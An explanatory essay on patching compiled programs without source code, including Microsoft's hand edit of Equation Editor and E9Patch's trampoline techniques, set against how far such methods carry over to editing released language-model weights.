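# Patching programs without source code, and how far the method carries over to editing released model weights

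## Compiled programs and released model weights

Binary patching means changing a compiled program directly, in the file that the computer runs, without using the source code. People do it when the source is secret or lost, and sometimes when they are in a hurry. *Editing binaries*, a practical essay, describes a startup that sent its users a broken version by mistake. The update system accepted only higher version numbers, so the staff spent an hour rebuilding the last good version under a new number, when changing the number inside the old file would have taken about a minute.

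Weight editing is a newer practice with a similar aim. Someone downloads a neural network's published weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and changes some of them to try to correct one behaviour without altering the rest. Both patching and weight editing start with a large file that mostly works but that nobody can read directly. How similar the two tasks are depends on what the files contain.

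### What a compiler produces and what it discards

A programmer writes source code as text, with names for variables and functions, comments, and visible loops and conditions. A compiler translates the text into an executable, which is a file of bytes. The processor decodes some of the bytes as instructions, and others are data, such as the messages the program prints.

*Editing binaries* uses a C program a few lines long as its example. The program prints "got an arg" if the user typed anything after its name, and "no args" otherwise. In the executable, one instruction performs this test by comparing a number in memory with 1. A conditional jump follows, at an address ending in efd (addresses are in base sixteen, which uses letters for the digits above nine). If the number is 1 or less, the processor jumps to the address ending in f19, where the "no args" code begins. Otherwise it runs the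 next instruction, which fetches the "got an arg" message, and then calls a library routine to print it. The order in which instructions run, including jumps and calls, is the program's control flow.

The jump contains the number 22, the distance in bytes from the end of the jump to its target, rather than the target's address, f19. The call and the instructions that fetch the messages work the same way. For example, "got an arg" is 76 bytes past the end of the instruction that fetches it. The first message takes up twelve bytes, including its line break and the zero byte that marks its end, and the second starts twelve bytes after the first, so there is no spare space between them.

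Suppose someone inserts another instruction just after the jump. Everything after the new instruction shifts, and every distance that spans the new bytes becomes wrong. If the source code is available, the compiler recalculates all the distances. Otherwise, the patcher has to find and correct each wrong one or avoid moving anything. *Match & Mend* (2025), which presents a patching tool for ARM processors, lists preserving these distances among the problems specific to patching.

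Pointers make this harder because they are addresses stored as numbers, often among the data, and look like any other number. *Match & Mend* treats pointer detection as a problem that existing techniques can solve. *SCRIBE* (2026), a tool that recompiles single functions and fits them back into the executable, is more cautious. It treats identifying pointers as hard and leaves the original code and data where they are. That caution seems right for someone repairing a single program, since one missed pointer can crash it.

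Compiled programs are also hard to read. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) describes what changes during compilation. Names and comments mostly disappear, along with much of the information about types, or what kind of thing each value is. Loops turn into jumps. Compilers also rearrange code for speed. One common rearrangement, inlining, copies the body of a function into the places that call it, so a single mistake in the source can appear at several addresses in the executable. Vendors then usually strip the file, deleting the table of function names. In an example from *SK2Decompile* (2025), names such as "deadlock_search" and "change_victim" are replaced by placeholders such as "sub_100390", which record only an address.

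Yang, Luo and Li (2026), in *Behavioral Containment*, show the effect on a function from LibXML2, a library for reading XML documents. They compare the source with the output of a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into C-like text. One line of the source fetches the dictionary of the document an item belongs to, which a reader can tell from the names. The decompiled version reads an address stored 64 bytes into the function's first argument, then fetches the value stored 152 bytes past that address. The function is one of about 2,300 in the file, and none of its internal names survive.

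Even finding the function to patch is hard. Yang and colleagues built a search tool that starts from that function's source code, which many patchers don't have. In 32,008 searches in stripped executables, it ranked the right function first 78 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the best earlier tool.

A plausible reconstruction of a program's source code is a great help in reading the program, but compiling it and installing the result in the original's place is risky. Different source texts can produce the same machine code, so it is impossible to tell from the machine code alone which text the programmer wrote (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Language models can now make readable guesses, but when Kohli and colleagues tested such methods on 45,000 samples, they did worse on heavily optimised code. Many recovered functions also compiled on their own but had the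 wrong signature, the list of inputs and outputs that the rest of the program relies on. A model can also write clean code that behaves slightly differently from the original, and published evaluations are poorly suited to detecting this. Of the 116 machine-learning studies whose evaluations Shimane and colleagues examined, 89 compared the output with a reference text, and far fewer ran the recovered code.

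### What a released model file holds

The Open Source Initiative defines weights as learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture, its fixed scheme of calculation, to produce an output from an input. A weights file is mostly a long series of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, each with a name and a shape. In one respect the file is better labelled than a stripped executable, because anyone can see which matrix belongs to the twelfth layer. But the individual numbers, rows and columns have no labels showing what they are for.

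Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a running vector, a list of several thousand numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads the running vector, calculates an update and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the running vector into a probability for each possible next token.

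A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately, and it contains the two matrices that matter most for editing. If h is the running vector, the block replaces it with

h + W₂ f(W₁h)

The first matrix, W₁, turns h into a longer vector, often four times as long. The function f then treats each entry of that longer vector on its own, for instance by setting negative numbers to zero. The second matrix, W₂, brings the result back to the original length so that the layer can add it to h. (The formula leaves out a rescaling of h beforehand, and many recent models have a third matrix beside W₁. The outline is the same.)

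Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. One row of W₁ determines which inputs activate it, and one column of W₂ determines what it adds to the running vector when it is active. The values of the neurons and the running vector during a run are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. If the running vector has 4,096 numbers and there are 16,384 neurons, W₁ and W₂ each hold about 67 million weights, and a large model has dozens of layers.

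Changing one matrix can affect every later layer, because later layers can all read what a layer adds to the shared running vector. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, observed in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that this sharing creates implicit weights between neurons in different layers, which are connections that don't appear in any matrix in the file.

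### Olah's comparison

The comparison between weights and executables is older than most work on editing, and its best-known version is a table in an informal note of June 2022, Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. In slightly different words, it pairs the following:

| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| The executable | The parameters, or weights |
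| The processor or virtual machine that runs it | The architecture |
| The contents of memory during a run | The activations of a layer |
| A variable, or its place in memory | A neuron, or a direction that stands for a feature |
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |

A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car in a picture. A direction is a particular mixture of neurons. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's procedure from its weights.

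Olah compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a program. Nobody can understand either by trying every possible input, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with input size. People can still reverse engineer programs, because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but a compiled operating system is also very large, and people have often come to understand such large programs eventually.

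The pairing of variables with neurons comes from a second step. A statement like y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so it cannot be understood without knowing what both activations represent. A reverse engineer therefore has to divide a program's memory into variables, and an interpretability researcher has to divide activations into parts that make sense separately. Olah thinks the way each system computes makes this division easier. Processors operate on bytes, which encourages programmers to keep one thing in each byte. The function f acts on one neuron at a time, which makes training more likely to put one feature in each neuron. Olah concedes that many neurons do not fit this pattern, because features can share neurons.

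Olah's argument gives good reason to think that a network can be understood. It is less clear whether it also shows that a network can be patched, and Olah does not claim that it does. A person can understand a machine and still find no way to alter one part of it alone. The closest thing to a patch in Olah's evidence comes from the talk, which mentions that researchers studied the curve-detecting neurons in an image-recognition network closely enough to rewrite that whole piece of the network by hand. This is an impressive check on their understanding, but it concerned a small and unusually tidy part of a vision model, and Olah says in the same talk that transformers have far more features sharing neurons.

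The table also has no row for the jump instruction, which much binary patching depends on. An ordinary transformer runs its layers in the same order whatever the input, so a jump has no obvious equivalent in the weights.

### Two differences, one of them in dispute

The first problem with the comparison, which Olah points out in his talk, is that a neural network's weights never had source code. A software team writes down its goals, writes source code to meet them, and compiles it. The makers of a neural network choose a training objective, and an automatic process turns that objective directly into weights. Someone patching an executable is looking for an intention that a programmer had and expressed, and can sometimes check a guess against documentation or an older version. A column of W₂ may have no such intention behind it.

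The other difference makes the network easier to modify. Training repeatedly measures the model's error, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes those changes. Anyone with the weights and some examples can continue this process, which is known as fine-tuning. It works because a slightly different weight generally gives a slightly different output. Machine code can't be adjusted gradually in this way, because even a small change to a byte can greatly change what the program does. In the program from *Editing binaries*, the conditional jump contains the byte 8e. Adding one, the smallest possible change, turns the instruction into "jump if greater", and the program then prints each message when it should print the other.

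Whether weights are a kind of source code rather than something like a binary is a practical question, because free-software licences and guidelines treat source code as the preferred form for making modifications. If people prefer to modify the weights, perhaps the weights qualify as source code.

The Open Source Initiative does not accept this in its Open Source AI Definition, published in 2024. Its preferred form includes the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same requirements apply to weights released on their own. The organisation does not regard the training data as source code either. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* states that the data is not necessarily what practitioners use when they modify a trained model. The same page calls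 comparisons between AI and software "rarely productive" when explaining why developers must release their training code although programmers need not release their compilers.

Developers of Debian, a free operating system, debated this question at length in 2025. A proposal in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), later withdrawn by its proposer, would have kept models without their original training data or program out of the main archive. In the mailing-list thread *Re: Proposal*, Aigars Mahinovs argued that someone adapting a language model to a particular company would prefer to modify the "binary". Russ Allbery (2025) replied that this is more like using a library without modifying it. He added that people seldom need to change the standard C library, but Debian still would not ship it without source. Mahinovs (2025) asked whether training data can be anyone's preferred form for modification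 if using it takes 100,000 specialised processors running for a month.

Mahinovs is right about what people do, and Allbery is right that weights leave some things out. In a later message, Allbery gave the example of the choices developers made in labelling the data. The most useful position for a patcher is that of Stefano Zacchiroli (2025), who expected most modifications of big models to start from the weights but held that the most general ones need the data and the whole training process. Zacchiroli also suggested that weights may be the first case of one artefact with several "source codes", each open to different kinds of change, which hardly anyone would say of machine code.

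The question remains open. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), the Open Source Initiative accepts that released weights allow fine-tuning but argues that they limit modification and study. In November the organisation began a series of public meetings, announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), on the future of its definition.

### What a patcher has to find out

Fine-tuning normally changes many weights at once. A weight edit changes only chosen weights and should alter one behaviour without affecting others. Researchers judge such edits by four measures, which an example can illustrate. Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 until 2022, when its name changed back to Astana. Suppose someone edits a model from 2021 so that it completes "The capital of Kazakhstan is" with "Astana".

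- **Reliability** is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompts that were the target of the edit, here that exact sentence.
- **Generalisation** is how often it gives the new answer to paraphrases, such as "Which city is Kazakhstan's capital?"
- **Locality** is how far its behaviour on unrelated prompts stays as it was, so that the capital of Uzbekistan is still Tashkent.
- **Portability** is how often it draws the right consequences from the new fact, for instance when someone asks for the capital of the country that contains the Baikonur spaceport.

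An edit can do well on the first of these and badly on the last. For example, a model that has only learned to produce one word after one sentence still counts as perfectly reliable.

The patcher must first decide where to make the change, among thousands of nameless functions or millions of unlabelled weights. An executable has no gap between one instruction and the next, and a matrix has no blank rows set aside for corrections, so new content has to displace something or go somewhere else. The patcher must also find out what else depends on the changed location. In an executable, this may be a jump from far away or a pointer that nobody recognised, and in a network it may be any later layer that reads the running vector. Finally, the patcher needs a way to judge whether the patch worked, since no one can try every input.

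## Overwriting instructions inside an executable

The simplest binary patch replaces some of a program's instructions and leaves everything else at its old address. Distances between the untouched instructions and pointers to them stay correct, including pointers the patcher never found. But the new instructions have to fit into whatever space the patcher can find among the old ones.

The work usually goes in this order:

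1. Reproduce the fault. Find an input that triggers it every time, and keep that input for the final test.
2. Disassemble the executable, which means translating its bytes into readable instructions.
3. Find the instructions responsible, usually by running the program on the bad input under a debugger, a tool that can stop a program at any instruction and show what is in memory.
4. Write a replacement that fits the bytes available. If it comes out shorter, fill the gap with nops, which are one-byte instructions that do nothing.
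5. Update everything that relied on the old instructions, such as other functions that call the changed one.
6. Save the file, then test it on the bad input and on ordinary ones.

A disassembler handles the routine work of patching. Hex-Rays' *Igor's tip of the week #37* explains how this works in IDA, the company's disassembler. The user can overwrite up to sixteen bytes at a time or, for some 32-bit x86 code, type an instruction for IDA to encode. IDA stores these edits in its database, where the user can list and revert them, and changes the executable only when the user applies them. During a debugging session, the same edits change the running program's memory, so the user can try a patch before saving it.

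DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) surveys tools from an American defence project for repairing old military software and sorts them into similar stages. Some tools describe the faulty path through the program, others help people understand a proposed patch, and the rest verify the patch. But much of the difficulty of steps 4 and 5 remains even with tools, as Microsoft's 2017 repair of Equation Editor shows.

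### A program from the year 2000

Equation Editor let people put formulas into Word documents. Design Science built it, and Microsoft included it in many versions of Office, according to Microsoft's *Error when editing an equation in Office*. Its executable, EQNEDT32.EXE, dated from November 2000. Office had long had a newer equation editor, but it could not edit formulas made with the old one.

In 2017 Denis Selianin of the security company Embedi found that a document could take control of Equation Editor by giving it a very long font name. The public catalogue of security flaws lists this one as CVE-2017-11882. The program copied the font name into a buffer, a fixed amount of memory, without checking that the name would fit. The buffer was on the stack, which holds functions' temporary values and the address at which the program should continue when a function finishes. A long enough name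 ran past the end of the buffer and replaced that address with one the attacker had chosen.

CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Office Equation Editor stack buffer overflow* (2017) adds that Equation Editor had none of the usual modern defences against this kind of attack. It also ran separately from Word, so protecting Word did not protect it.

Microsoft released a repaired version of Equation Editor on 14 November. Three days later, Kolsek (2017) compared it with the old one in *Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?* and concluded that someone had edited the file by hand. Kolsek works on 0patch, a service that supplies patches for other companies' programs.

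The main evidence that the file was edited directly is that every function in the new version starts at the same address as before, although five functions changed and the file is over 500 kilobytes long. A compiler normally places functions one after another, so when one changes length, the later ones move. A rebuild from altered source code would be very unlikely to leave them all at their old addresses. Smaller traces in the code also suggest direct editing.

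SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Manually Patched Office Component* mentions a suggestion that Microsoft had lost the source code. Such a loss is plausible for an old program that another company wrote, but it is still a guess, and Microsoft declined to comment for the article.

### A new parameter, and two callers to match

The most heavily modified function, at address 4164FA, copies text one character at a time into a buffer supplied by the calling function. The old version received the buffer's address but not its size, so it could stop only when it reached the end of the text.

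The patcher added a parameter for the buffer's length. The loop now ends when the text runs out or the buffer is full. The function then writes a zero byte to mark the end of the text, since text cut short would otherwise lack one. Even with these additions, the function was 14 bytes shorter than before, so the patcher filled the gap with bytes of the value CC.

A new parameter works only if the callers supply it. In this program, a caller puts each input on the stack with the push instruction, and the function reads it from a fixed position. If a caller had kept pushing only the old inputs, the function would have read whatever was in the next position as the buffer's length. A large number there would have made the new check useless, and a small one would have cut off legitimate text.

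*SCRIBE* faces the same hazard when it recompiles a function that calls others. The tool is designed to overestimate how many inputs each call needs, because a function ignores an extra input but behaves unpredictably if one is missing.

Exactly two functions call the function at 4164FA. One has a buffer of 256 bytes and the other a buffer of 500, so each needed a push instruction with its own buffer size. The instruction takes five bytes, one for the operation and four for the number, because the two-byte form only goes up to 127. Neither caller could grow, so the patcher had to find five bytes inside each.

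In the caller at 43B418, the old code kept a temporary value on the stack. The patcher moved it to ebx, a register (a storage slot inside the processor). Instructions that refer to a register are often shorter than those that refer to the stack, and the change freed enough bytes for the push. This works only if no other code needs ebx in the meantime. The function still reserves 268 bytes of stack, although it now needs only 264. Kolsek took this as further evidence of a hand edit, since a compiler would have adjusted the figure.

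At the other caller, at 4181FA, the patcher had inserted the push at the start of a block of instructions and moved the rest of the block down by five bytes. This puzzled Kolsek at first because it seemed to overwrite nothing useful. The old block had ended with a surplus jump instruction, which the patcher could safely overwrite. The patcher then only had to correct the stored distances in any calls or jumps that had moved while their targets had not. Kolsek suspected that somebody had shortened the block by hand years earlier and left the jump behind, but acknowledged that it might be a coincidence.

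Anyone who changes a function's interface, meaning the inputs it expects and the result it returns, also has to find and change every caller. This is manageable with two callers, but a commonly used function might have hundreds, and some might call it through pointers that a disassembler does not recognise.

One response is to avoid such changes. *Runtime Software Patching* (2022), a survey of ways to patch programs while they run, describes a system that uses instruction-level patches only for security fixes that don't change the number or types of a function's parameters. Microsoft's patcher could have done something similar by writing a fixed limit of 256 into the function at 4164FA. Both buffers would have been safe and neither caller would have needed a new push instruction, but the second caller would have lost text that its buffer had room for.

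### Six more checks and a slower copy

The other two changed functions, at 41160F and 4219F0, copy text into buffers that appear to hold 32 bytes. The compiler had inlined memcpy, the standard routine for copying memory, so the copying code is inside the functions themselves. The patcher added a length check before six of these copies to limit each one to 32 bytes.

In the usual encoding, the comparison takes three bytes, the conditional jump takes two, and the instruction that sets the number to 32 takes five. The total is ten bytes, which matches the extra space 0patch says the patch needed. The patcher also wanted to write a zero byte after the copied text.

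The space came from the copying code. The compiler had optimized it for speed, so it copied four bytes at a time and then used a second instruction for the one, two or three bytes left over. Copying everything one byte at a time gives the same result with fewer instructions. Kolsek estimated that this adds perhaps a nanosecond or two, which nobody will notice when the text is a font name. In Kolsek's example, the check and the zero byte fitted, with one byte left over for a nop.

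The patcher found room by using a register, overwriting a surplus jump, and making a copy operation slower. None of these tricks is general, because another function may not have a surplus jump or a wasteful copy operation. 0patch points out that some code may already be so compact that making room would take an unacceptable amount of work.

0patch has an interest in saying so, because its method puts the new code elsewhere in memory and sends the program there with a trampoline, added code that the program reaches by a jump. But *SCRIBE*, which has no such product to promote, reaches a similar view. The tool it describes writes a recompiled function over the original only if the new one is smaller, and otherwise looks for space elsewhere.

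The length of a replacement can also depend on where it goes, so the patcher can't be sure how long it is until its location is chosen. *Match & Mend* gives an example from ARM processors, where a conditional jump takes two bytes if its target is close and four if it is far away. When the tool moves such a jump away from its target, the instruction may double in length and shift everything after it by two bytes.

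Some useful edits need no extra space because they only change an existing value. Microsoft's patcher changed both the version number and the build date to 14 August 2017. The patcher also changed a setting in the file's header so that Windows would load the program at an unpredictable address. The exploit document Embedi made to demonstrate the attack relied on an instruction always being at the same address. Kolsek and the CERT Coordination Center both judged that the new setting would be enough to stop it.

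### Which change stopped the exploit

Kolsek's article originally said that the new parameter fixed the flaw Embedi had reported, and that the six length checks guarded against other attacks. SecurityWeek's report repeats this incorrect explanation.

Embedi published its exploit a few days later, and 0patch ran it under a debugger. The exploit went through the function at 41160F, which had five changed blocks. The first of those blocks, which contained one of the six length checks, stopped the exploit. Kolsek corrected the article on 21 November.

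The mistake is understandable because the function at 4164FA had changed the most and copied text without checking its length, which seemed to be what Embedi's research was about. But Kolsek had two versions of the file and no input that triggered the reported fault. Comparing the files could show where Microsoft had changed the code, but not which changes mattered for a particular attack. A patch based on that first analysis, adding only the new parameter, would probably have left Embedi's exploit working. This is the practical reason for reproducing the fault before doing anything else.

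The confusion may have continued after Kolsek corrected his error. In *Many Formulas, One Calc*, published seven weeks after the correction, Gull and Ben Simon (2018) describe the original flaw as a loop that read bytes until it reached a zero. That sounds more like the function at 4164FA than the copy at 41160F.

### The flaw that remained

While waiting for Embedi's exploit, 0patch tried to make its own. The day before Embedi published, the team produced a Word file with a long font name that crashed Equation Editor. They then installed Microsoft's update, but the file still crashed Equation Editor. At first they assumed they had installed the update incorrectly.

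0patch's *The Bug That Killed Equation Editor* (2018) explains that the patched program shortened the font name to 256 bytes, but another function later copied it into a 32-byte buffer, again without checking its length. Up to 224 bytes therefore ran over the end. This flaw became CVE-2018-0802, and Microsoft apparently received seven reports of it.

Gull and Ben Simon found a different unchecked copy, which Microsoft fixed under the same number. The original faulty loop called a routine to read each byte, so they listed the other functions that called that routine. Through one of these, they found code that reads the size of a formula's text and copies as many bytes as the document specifies. A patcher who has just fixed one careless use of a routine can make the same search, and it may well be the easiest way to find the next flaw.

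AhnLab's *Equation Editor Vulnerabilities* correctly attributes the new flaw to the first update, which did not cover every potentially vulnerable place. The case 0patch found suggests a more specific cause. A limit of 256 bytes was right for the buffer it protected but far too high for the next buffer the text went into. Updating everything that depends on a change therefore includes tracing where the data goes next, as well as finding the callers.

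On 9 January 2018 Microsoft removed Equation Editor from Office, citing "security issues with its implementation". *Micropatching Brings The Abandoned Equation Editor Back To Life* (Kolsek, 2018) reports that Microsoft had learned of eight new flaws since the manual patch. Kolsek believes the company gave up because patching by hand was too expensive, as each repair would probably need a new way to save space.

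The effort probably did matter, but a lack of space in the executable cannot have ruled out a repair for the flaw that 0patch reported. 0patch had also patched that flaw by hand, directly in the executable, and had sent Microsoft the finished file in November. Eight new flaws in an old program with a modern replacement may have been reason enough for Microsoft to withdraw it, eight weeks after releasing its own hand-edited version.

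## Redirecting execution to added code

When a repair does not fit among the old instructions, the patcher can put it elsewhere in memory, in a block of code called a trampoline, as 0patch does. A jump in the original code leads to the trampoline, which ends with a jump back. This arrangement is called an inline hook. Hunt and Brubacher (1999) trace such patches back to the beginning of digital computing and present Detours, a Microsoft library that hooks functions in Windows programs.

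### The five-byte jump

On the x86 processors in most PCs, the usual jump takes five bytes. The first byte, e9, identifies the instruction, and the other four hold an offset, the distance from the end of the jump to its destination. Installing a hook takes four steps:

1. Reserve memory for the trampoline.
2. Copy whole instructions from the target into the trampoline until the copies cover at least five bytes. These are the displaced instructions.
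3. Add the new code, and a jump back to the first instruction that was not copied.
4. Write the five-byte jump over the start of the target.

(Hunt and Brubacher use "trampoline" only for the displaced instructions and the jump back. In their design, the new code is a separate function that can run the original before, after or instead of its own work.)

The offset comes from a subtraction:

offset = destination − (address of the jump + 5)

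In an example from *Dangerous Detours, Part 3* (2008), the jump is at address 401031 and the new code is at 40101d. The jump ends at 401036, so the offset is −25. As a 32-bit number in base sixteen, −25 is ffffffe7. The processor stores the lowest byte first, so the whole jump is e9 e7 ff ff ff.

A four-byte offset can reach about two gigabytes in either direction. A 64-bit program's memory can extend much further, and no direct 64-bit jump exists, according to a comment in *interception win*, part of the widely used LLVM compiler tools. Trampolines therefore have to be fairly close to the code that jumps to them.

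In MalwareTech's *Inline Hooking for Programmers*, the displaced instructions are the first three of the Windows function MessageBoxA, and they total exactly five bytes. Instructions rarely fit that length exactly. An x86 instruction can be up to fifteen bytes long, so if a four-byte instruction comes before a fifteen-byte one, the trampoline has to hold all nineteen bytes. The patcher must also correct any stored distances in the copies. If a displaced instruction is the faulty one, the patcher can leave it out.

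The new code must also leave the processor's registers as they were, because the compiler arranged their contents without allowing for extra code. It must preserve the flags too, which are single bits that record results such as whether the last two numbers compared were equal. The conditional jump in the program from *Editing binaries* depends on the flags, so if someone hooks that jump and the new code does arithmetic before the jump runs, the program may print the wrong message.

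*Kernel Probes (Kprobes)*, by Keniston, Panchamukhi and Hiramatsu, describes the general solution in Linux, which lets people attach code to almost any instruction in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The trampoline saves all the registers, calls the new code, restores the registers, runs the displaced instructions and jumps back. A very short patch can skip saving the flags if its instructions only copy values, because such instructions don't change the flags.

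### When the target is too short

If the target instruction is shorter than five bytes, the jump also overwrites at least part of the next one. *Dangerous Detours, Part 3* shows how this can crash a program. Its example function starts at 401031 with a two-byte instruction that sets a register to zero. A loop begins at 401033 with a call to another function. Detours moves both instructions to the trampoline, where they run correctly the first time. The unchanged jump at the end of the loop then sends the processor back to 401033, which now holds the third byte of the new jump. The processor tries to decode an instruction starting at that byte, and the program crashes.

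Overwriting the next instruction is safe only if nothing ever jumps to it. This is difficult to establish because indirect jumps take their destination from a register or from memory, so the destination does not appear in the code. According to Keniston and colleagues, Linux checks the whole function and does not install the five-byte jump if it finds any indirect jump, any direct jump into the bytes after the first, or any instruction whose error handling might lead back into them.

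When the check fails, Linux keeps a breakpoint there instead. This is the one-byte instruction cc, the same byte that Microsoft's patcher used as filler in Equation Editor. It interrupts the program and starts a handler, which can do the patch's work. It always fits because it is only one byte, but interrupting the program is slow. On processors from around 2005, each breakpoint took 0.5 to 1 microseconds, compared with 0.07 to 0.1 for the jump.

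Some compilers leave room for hooks. According to a comment in Mozilla's Firefox source code, functions in 32-bit Windows libraries begin with a two-byte instruction that does nothing, and the five bytes just before it are unused. A patcher can put the long jump in those five bytes and replace the two-byte instruction with a short jump to it. This helps when redirecting whole functions, but a fault may be anywhere inside one.

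### E9Patch's four kinds of jump

*Binary Rewriting without Control Flow Recovery* (Duck, Gao and Roychoudhury, 2020) presents E9Patch, a tool that hooks short instructions without knowing where any jump goes. It treats every instruction as a possible destination, so after patching, the address of each original instruction still leads to that instruction, to an exact equivalent, or to the patch. This standard is stricter than locality in weight editing, which people can check only on a sample of prompts.

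Duck and colleagues explain the method with an example of four instructions. The one to hook is the first, a mov that copies a register into memory. An add, an xor and a comparison follow. In the table, XX and YY are bytes whose values the tool can choose.

| | mov | add | xor | comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 89 03 | 48 83 c0 20 | 48 31 c1 | 83 7b fc 4d |
| Punned jump | e9 XX XX | 48 83 c0 20 | 48 31 c1 | 83 7b fc 4d |
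| Jump with one byte of padding | 48 e9 XX | 48 83 c0 20 | 48 31 c1 | 83 7b fc 4d |
| Jump with two bytes of padding | 48 26 e9 | 48 83 c0 20 | 48 31 c1 | 83 7b fc 4d |
| Successor eviction | e9 XX XX | e9 YY YY YY | 48 31 c1 | 83 7b fc 4d |
| Neighbour eviction | eb 07 03 | 48 83 c0 20 | e9 YY e9 | 83 7b fc 4d |

A punned jump, an idea from earlier work on monitoring running programs, replaces the three-byte mov with a five-byte jump whose last two bytes are also the first two bytes of the add. Those bytes, 48 and 83, keep their values. The processor reads them as the end of the jump's offset if execution arrives at the start of the mov, and still reads them as part of the add if execution arrives at the start of the add.

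However, the shared bytes restrict where the trampoline can go. The offset is stored lowest byte first, so 48 and 83 become its high bytes, giving 8348XXXX. This offset is negative, as is any whose first hex digit is 8 or higher. Many executables load at a low fixed address, where such a large backward jump would land below address zero. The example assumes such an executable, so the punned jump fails.

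Padding shifts the jump so that it shares different bytes. The bytes 48 and 26 are prefixes, which alter some instructions but have no effect on this jump. With one prefix in front, the offset becomes c08348XX, which is still negative. With both, it becomes 20c08348, which is positive. But this leaves the tool no free bytes, so the trampoline has to go at one exact address, which may already be occupied.

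Successor eviction changes the bytes that the jump written over the mov has to share. The tool moves the add to its own small trampoline, which runs the add and jumps back, and replaces the original add with a jump to that trampoline. Code that jumps to the add's old address still runs the add. The jump written over the mov now shares the bytes e9 and YY, so its offset is YYe9XXXX, and the tool can choose a YY that makes the offset positive.

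The tool uses neighbour eviction when all of this fails. It looks for an instruction within reach of a short jump, which takes only two bytes (eb and a one-byte offset) and can go up to 127 bytes forward or 128 back. In the example it picks the xor and overwrites its three bytes with the starts of two overlapping jumps. The first jump leads to a trampoline that runs the xor. The second starts at the xor's last byte, uses the four bytes of the comparison as its offset, and leads to the patch. The mov becomes eb 07, a short jump to that last byte. If instructions average four bytes, about 64 of them are within range, so the tool will usually find one that works.

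Sharing bytes also makes patches depend on one another, because a byte that forms part of one jump's offset can't change afterwards. A jump shares only bytes that come later in the file, so E9Patch works from the highest address to the lowest and records which bytes it must not change. One-byte instructions remain difficult because they leave no room for padding and allow only one possible short jump.

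### A repair that changes five bytes

Duck and colleagues used neighbour eviction to repair CVE-2019-18408, a flaw in libarchive, a library that reads compressed archives. After certain errors, the library freed a block of memory but could still use it later. The developers' fix adds one line of source code just after the memory is freed. The line sets the field start_new_table to 1, so that the library builds a new table next time.

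For the demonstration, Duck and colleagues assumed that the source code was unavailable. They chose to hook the instruction right after the call that frees the memory, at address 422a61. It is only two bytes long, and an ordinary jump, a punned jump, padding and successor eviction all failed there. The tool therefore replaced it with a short jump, eb 70, to address 422ad3. That address is inside a four-byte test instruction, which the tool evicted. Two jumps now overlap in and around the old test:

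| Address | Old byte | New byte | Role in the jump to the evicted test | Role in the jump to the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 422ad1 | f6 | e9 | start of jump | |
| 422ad2 | 43 | 00 | offset | |
| 422ad3 | 18 | e9 | offset | start of jump |
| 422ad4 | 02 | 02 | offset | offset |
| 422ad5 | 74 | 74 | offset | offset |
| 422ad6 | 27 | 27 | | offset |
| 422ad7 | 49 | 49 | | offset |

The jump to the patch has an offset of 49277402, which consists entirely of bytes that were already there. The jump ends at 422ad8, and adding the offset gives 49699eda, so the patch had to go at that address. The trampoline there runs the displaced instruction, writes 1 into start_new_table and jumps back to 422a63, the next original instruction.

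The jump to the evicted test had one free byte, which the tool set to 00. The subtraction from earlier confirms the jump's offset: 744513d6 − (422ad1 + 5) = 7402e900. At 744513d6, a trampoline runs the test and then jumps to 422ad5, where a conditional jump uses the result. The result is still available there because an ordinary jump does not affect the flags.

The repair changes only five bytes of the original code, two at the hooked instruction and three at the evicted one. The rest of the repair is in the trampolines and in a small piece of code that loads them when the program starts. The result is hard to read, and Duck and colleagues call it spaghetti code. But the patcher needed to understand only a small region of the file, and any jump to the old test still works.

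### How often the hooks fit

Most repairs need only a few hooks. Duck and colleagues tested E9Patch harder by trying to hook every jump instruction in a large set of programs, and then every instruction that might write to the heap, which is the memory a program requests while it runs. In total, E9Patch hooked about 10.5 million instructions and failed on 1,098, or roughly one in 10,000.

The new techniques account for much of this. The table gives average coverage for a standard set of benchmark programs, which Duck and colleagues deliberately compiled to load at low fixed addresses.

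| Techniques in use | Jump instructions hooked | Heap writes hooked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and punned jumps | 72.79% | 81.63% |
| With padding as well | 86.74% | 97.31% |
| With successor eviction as well | 90.47% | 97.91% |
| With neighbour eviction as well | 99.94% | 99.99% |

Coverage was lowest in two programs whose large blocks of data left little memory for trampolines. Duck and colleagues recompiled both to run at any address, which allows backward jumps, and every hook then fitted.

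Chrome already runs at any address, and E9Patch hooked practically all of its 3.8 million jumps and 2.6 million heap writes. In Firefox's main library, it hooked 99.99 per cent of about 1.5 million jumps. The Chrome figures leave out a section near the start of its code, less than 2.5 per cent of the total, where code and data are mixed. Duck and colleagues skipped this section because E9Patch relies on a separate disassembler to find where instructions begin, and the simple one used in this test could not handle the mixture.

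Scattered trampolines can also make the patched file much larger. E9Patch packs them together in the file and has the loader place copies at the addresses the jumps lead to. When E9Patch hooked every jump, the files grew by 57 per cent with this packing and by more than 2,200 per cent without it.

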